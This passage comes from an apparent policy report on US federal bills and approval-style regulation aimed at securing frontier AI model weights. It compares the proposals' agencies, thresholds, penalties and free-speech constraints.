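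4. **Release.** The regulator sets the conditions for using the model and the security measures that must continue afterwards.

The first step, an inspection before training, matters most for weight security because it would ensure that the defences were in place before there were any weights to steal. The voluntary federal reviews come only shortly before release, when the weights already exist.

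*Certified Safe* compares AI with medicines before 1938. In 1937, a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Officials were able to collect the unsold medicine, but they could not recover stolen weights in the same way, which strengthens the argument for acting early.

The proposal concedes some large problems. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to release, or reliable tests for each one. A compute threshold may cover harmless models, and a developer could use an unapproved model internally. The process could also slow American companies. A legal deadline for the regulator would limit delays, but a short one can make the review superficial. The 1938 law gave officials only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress later tripled the time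 limit.

Aviation also shows the risk of regulatory capture. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

Congress could adopt the first step without the others. Inspectors know much more about testing access controls than about proving that a new model is safe, so an agency could approve a developer's security without judging the model's safety.

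### Bills that would name a lead agency

None of the main bills goes as far as *Certified Safe*. They differ most in whether the lead agency could require anything.

| Bill | Lead agency | Holders covered | Duty to protect weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Commerce Department, through a new under secretary | Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow practices that meet federal minimums |
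| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Energy Department | Those who develop, own or substantially modify a system above 10²⁶ operations | None |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | A centre in NIST, part of Commerce | Developers that volunteer | None |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | NIST's existing AI centre | None | None; voluntary standards only |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Department of Homeland Security | Developers of advanced AI systems | None reported |

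The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do the most for weight security. It would require large developers to protect "nonpublic" weights. That term is clearer than "unreleased", which the state laws use, because it plainly covers a closed model after launch. The under secretary would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' practices. Those requirements could specify which attackers to stop, though the bill doesn't require it.

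Under the bill, any unauthorised access to weights would be a reportable incident, even if it injured nobody, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would replace much of the three state laws, but it would impose stronger duties for weights than they do.

A developer counts as large if, over three years, it and its affiliates have spent at least $1 billion on AI and had more than $50 million in revenue. That revenue threshold is far below the states' $500 million a year, so the definition would leave out fewer well-funded developers. It would still leave out start-ups with no revenue, as well as cloud hosts and contractors that had not trained their own model.

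The biggest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. Verifiers who depend on a few rich clients have a reason to be lenient, so the bill would require all verifiers to prove their independence and would revoke their licence if a model they verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless they had warned the developer. However, the verifier must ask whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a very useful model could pass with mediocre security.

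*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post, criticises the bill for letting the under secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. If training became more efficient, a dangerous model could take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. Delay is another risk, because developers would have to publish their practices a year after the bill became law. If the federal minimums were not ready by then, developers would start by setting their own.

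The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a system until they complied, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly in testing.

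The Energy Department has relevant experience because it runs classified laboratories and guards weapons-grade nuclear material. However, the bill sets no rules for how developers must protect their weights or how the department must protect the copies it receives. It could therefore create another valuable target without making the original weights any safer. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money and predicts that its information requirements will develop into active regulation. The department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days, which could include licensing and security standards. A broader draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn has sections with the same headings as the bill.

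Other bills would strengthen the government's expertise without giving it new powers. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would create a centre to evaluate security against threats such as tampering and model extraction, and would give it $20 million a year. The centre could not issue rules, and no government could regulate a developer using information that the developer had given the centre. This would encourage companies to be frank, but an official who learned of a serious weakness could not use that information to require a repair. An earlier House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the existing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would have the centre write voluntary standards, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate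 bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown could stop a misbehaving model on the developer's servers but would not affect a stolen copy. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill drafted by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That duty might cover careless storage of weights, depending on how the final text defines it.

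Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September, but House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against burdensome rules (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any of these bills not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress.

### Free speech limits on licensing

The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code can be speech but gave the government more freedom to regulate what code does. It is unsettled how these decisions apply to model weights, which people can't read but which researchers publish for others to study.

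A duty to guard private weights should be fairly safe from the objection that it restrains speech, because it doesn't stop anyone from saying anything. Requiring a licence to publish weights is much more open to that objection. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts an open release as deployment, so its ban would apply to publication. Developers could argue that this restrains speech, though officials could not refuse permission on the grounds that they disliked a model's test results.

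The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also block a publication. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These protections resemble those the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), so they should help the orders survive a challenge. Approval regulation would need similar protections. It would also need precise criteria, which nobody has written yet.

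The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent a repeat of the confidential letter that shut down Claude Fable 5, unless Commerce gave a different reason.

### What developers have asked for

Leading developers have supported national regulation for years. *Certified Safe* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among those who publicly backed approval regulation in 2023. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Slower development would give security teams time to catch up, but it would not itself set a legal standard for guarding weights. Anthropic's June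 proposal for rules based on research spending is more specific about the law.

The industry has not always agreed about how dangerous advanced AI is. Mitch and colleagues quote Meta's chief AI scientist, who in 2023 called fears of societal threats from it "preposterously ridiculous". A company with that view has little reason to accept expensive defences against foreign spies.

President Trump dismissed the September appeals by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. One answer is that regulation can help large companies, which can spread the cost of a security team over billions in sales, while a small rival may have to give up. A single federal law could also free large companies from stricter state rules.

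Developers also have a better reason to want regulation. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't, so even one that wants better protection may wait for a rule that binds everyone. Both motives lead developers to make the same public statements, so lawmakers could learn more from whether a developer supports unannounced inspections, government penetration tests and fines large enough to hurt it.

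Small companies also want to influence federal AI rules. In September two House members, one from each party, announced a caucus for small AI businesses that will work on a federal framework, according to Solender. These companies have good reason to resist rules designed for companies with the budgets of OpenAI or Google. They could reasonably ask for more time, money and technical help to secure their weights, but a lower standard for equally dangerous weights would mainly benefit people trying to steal them.
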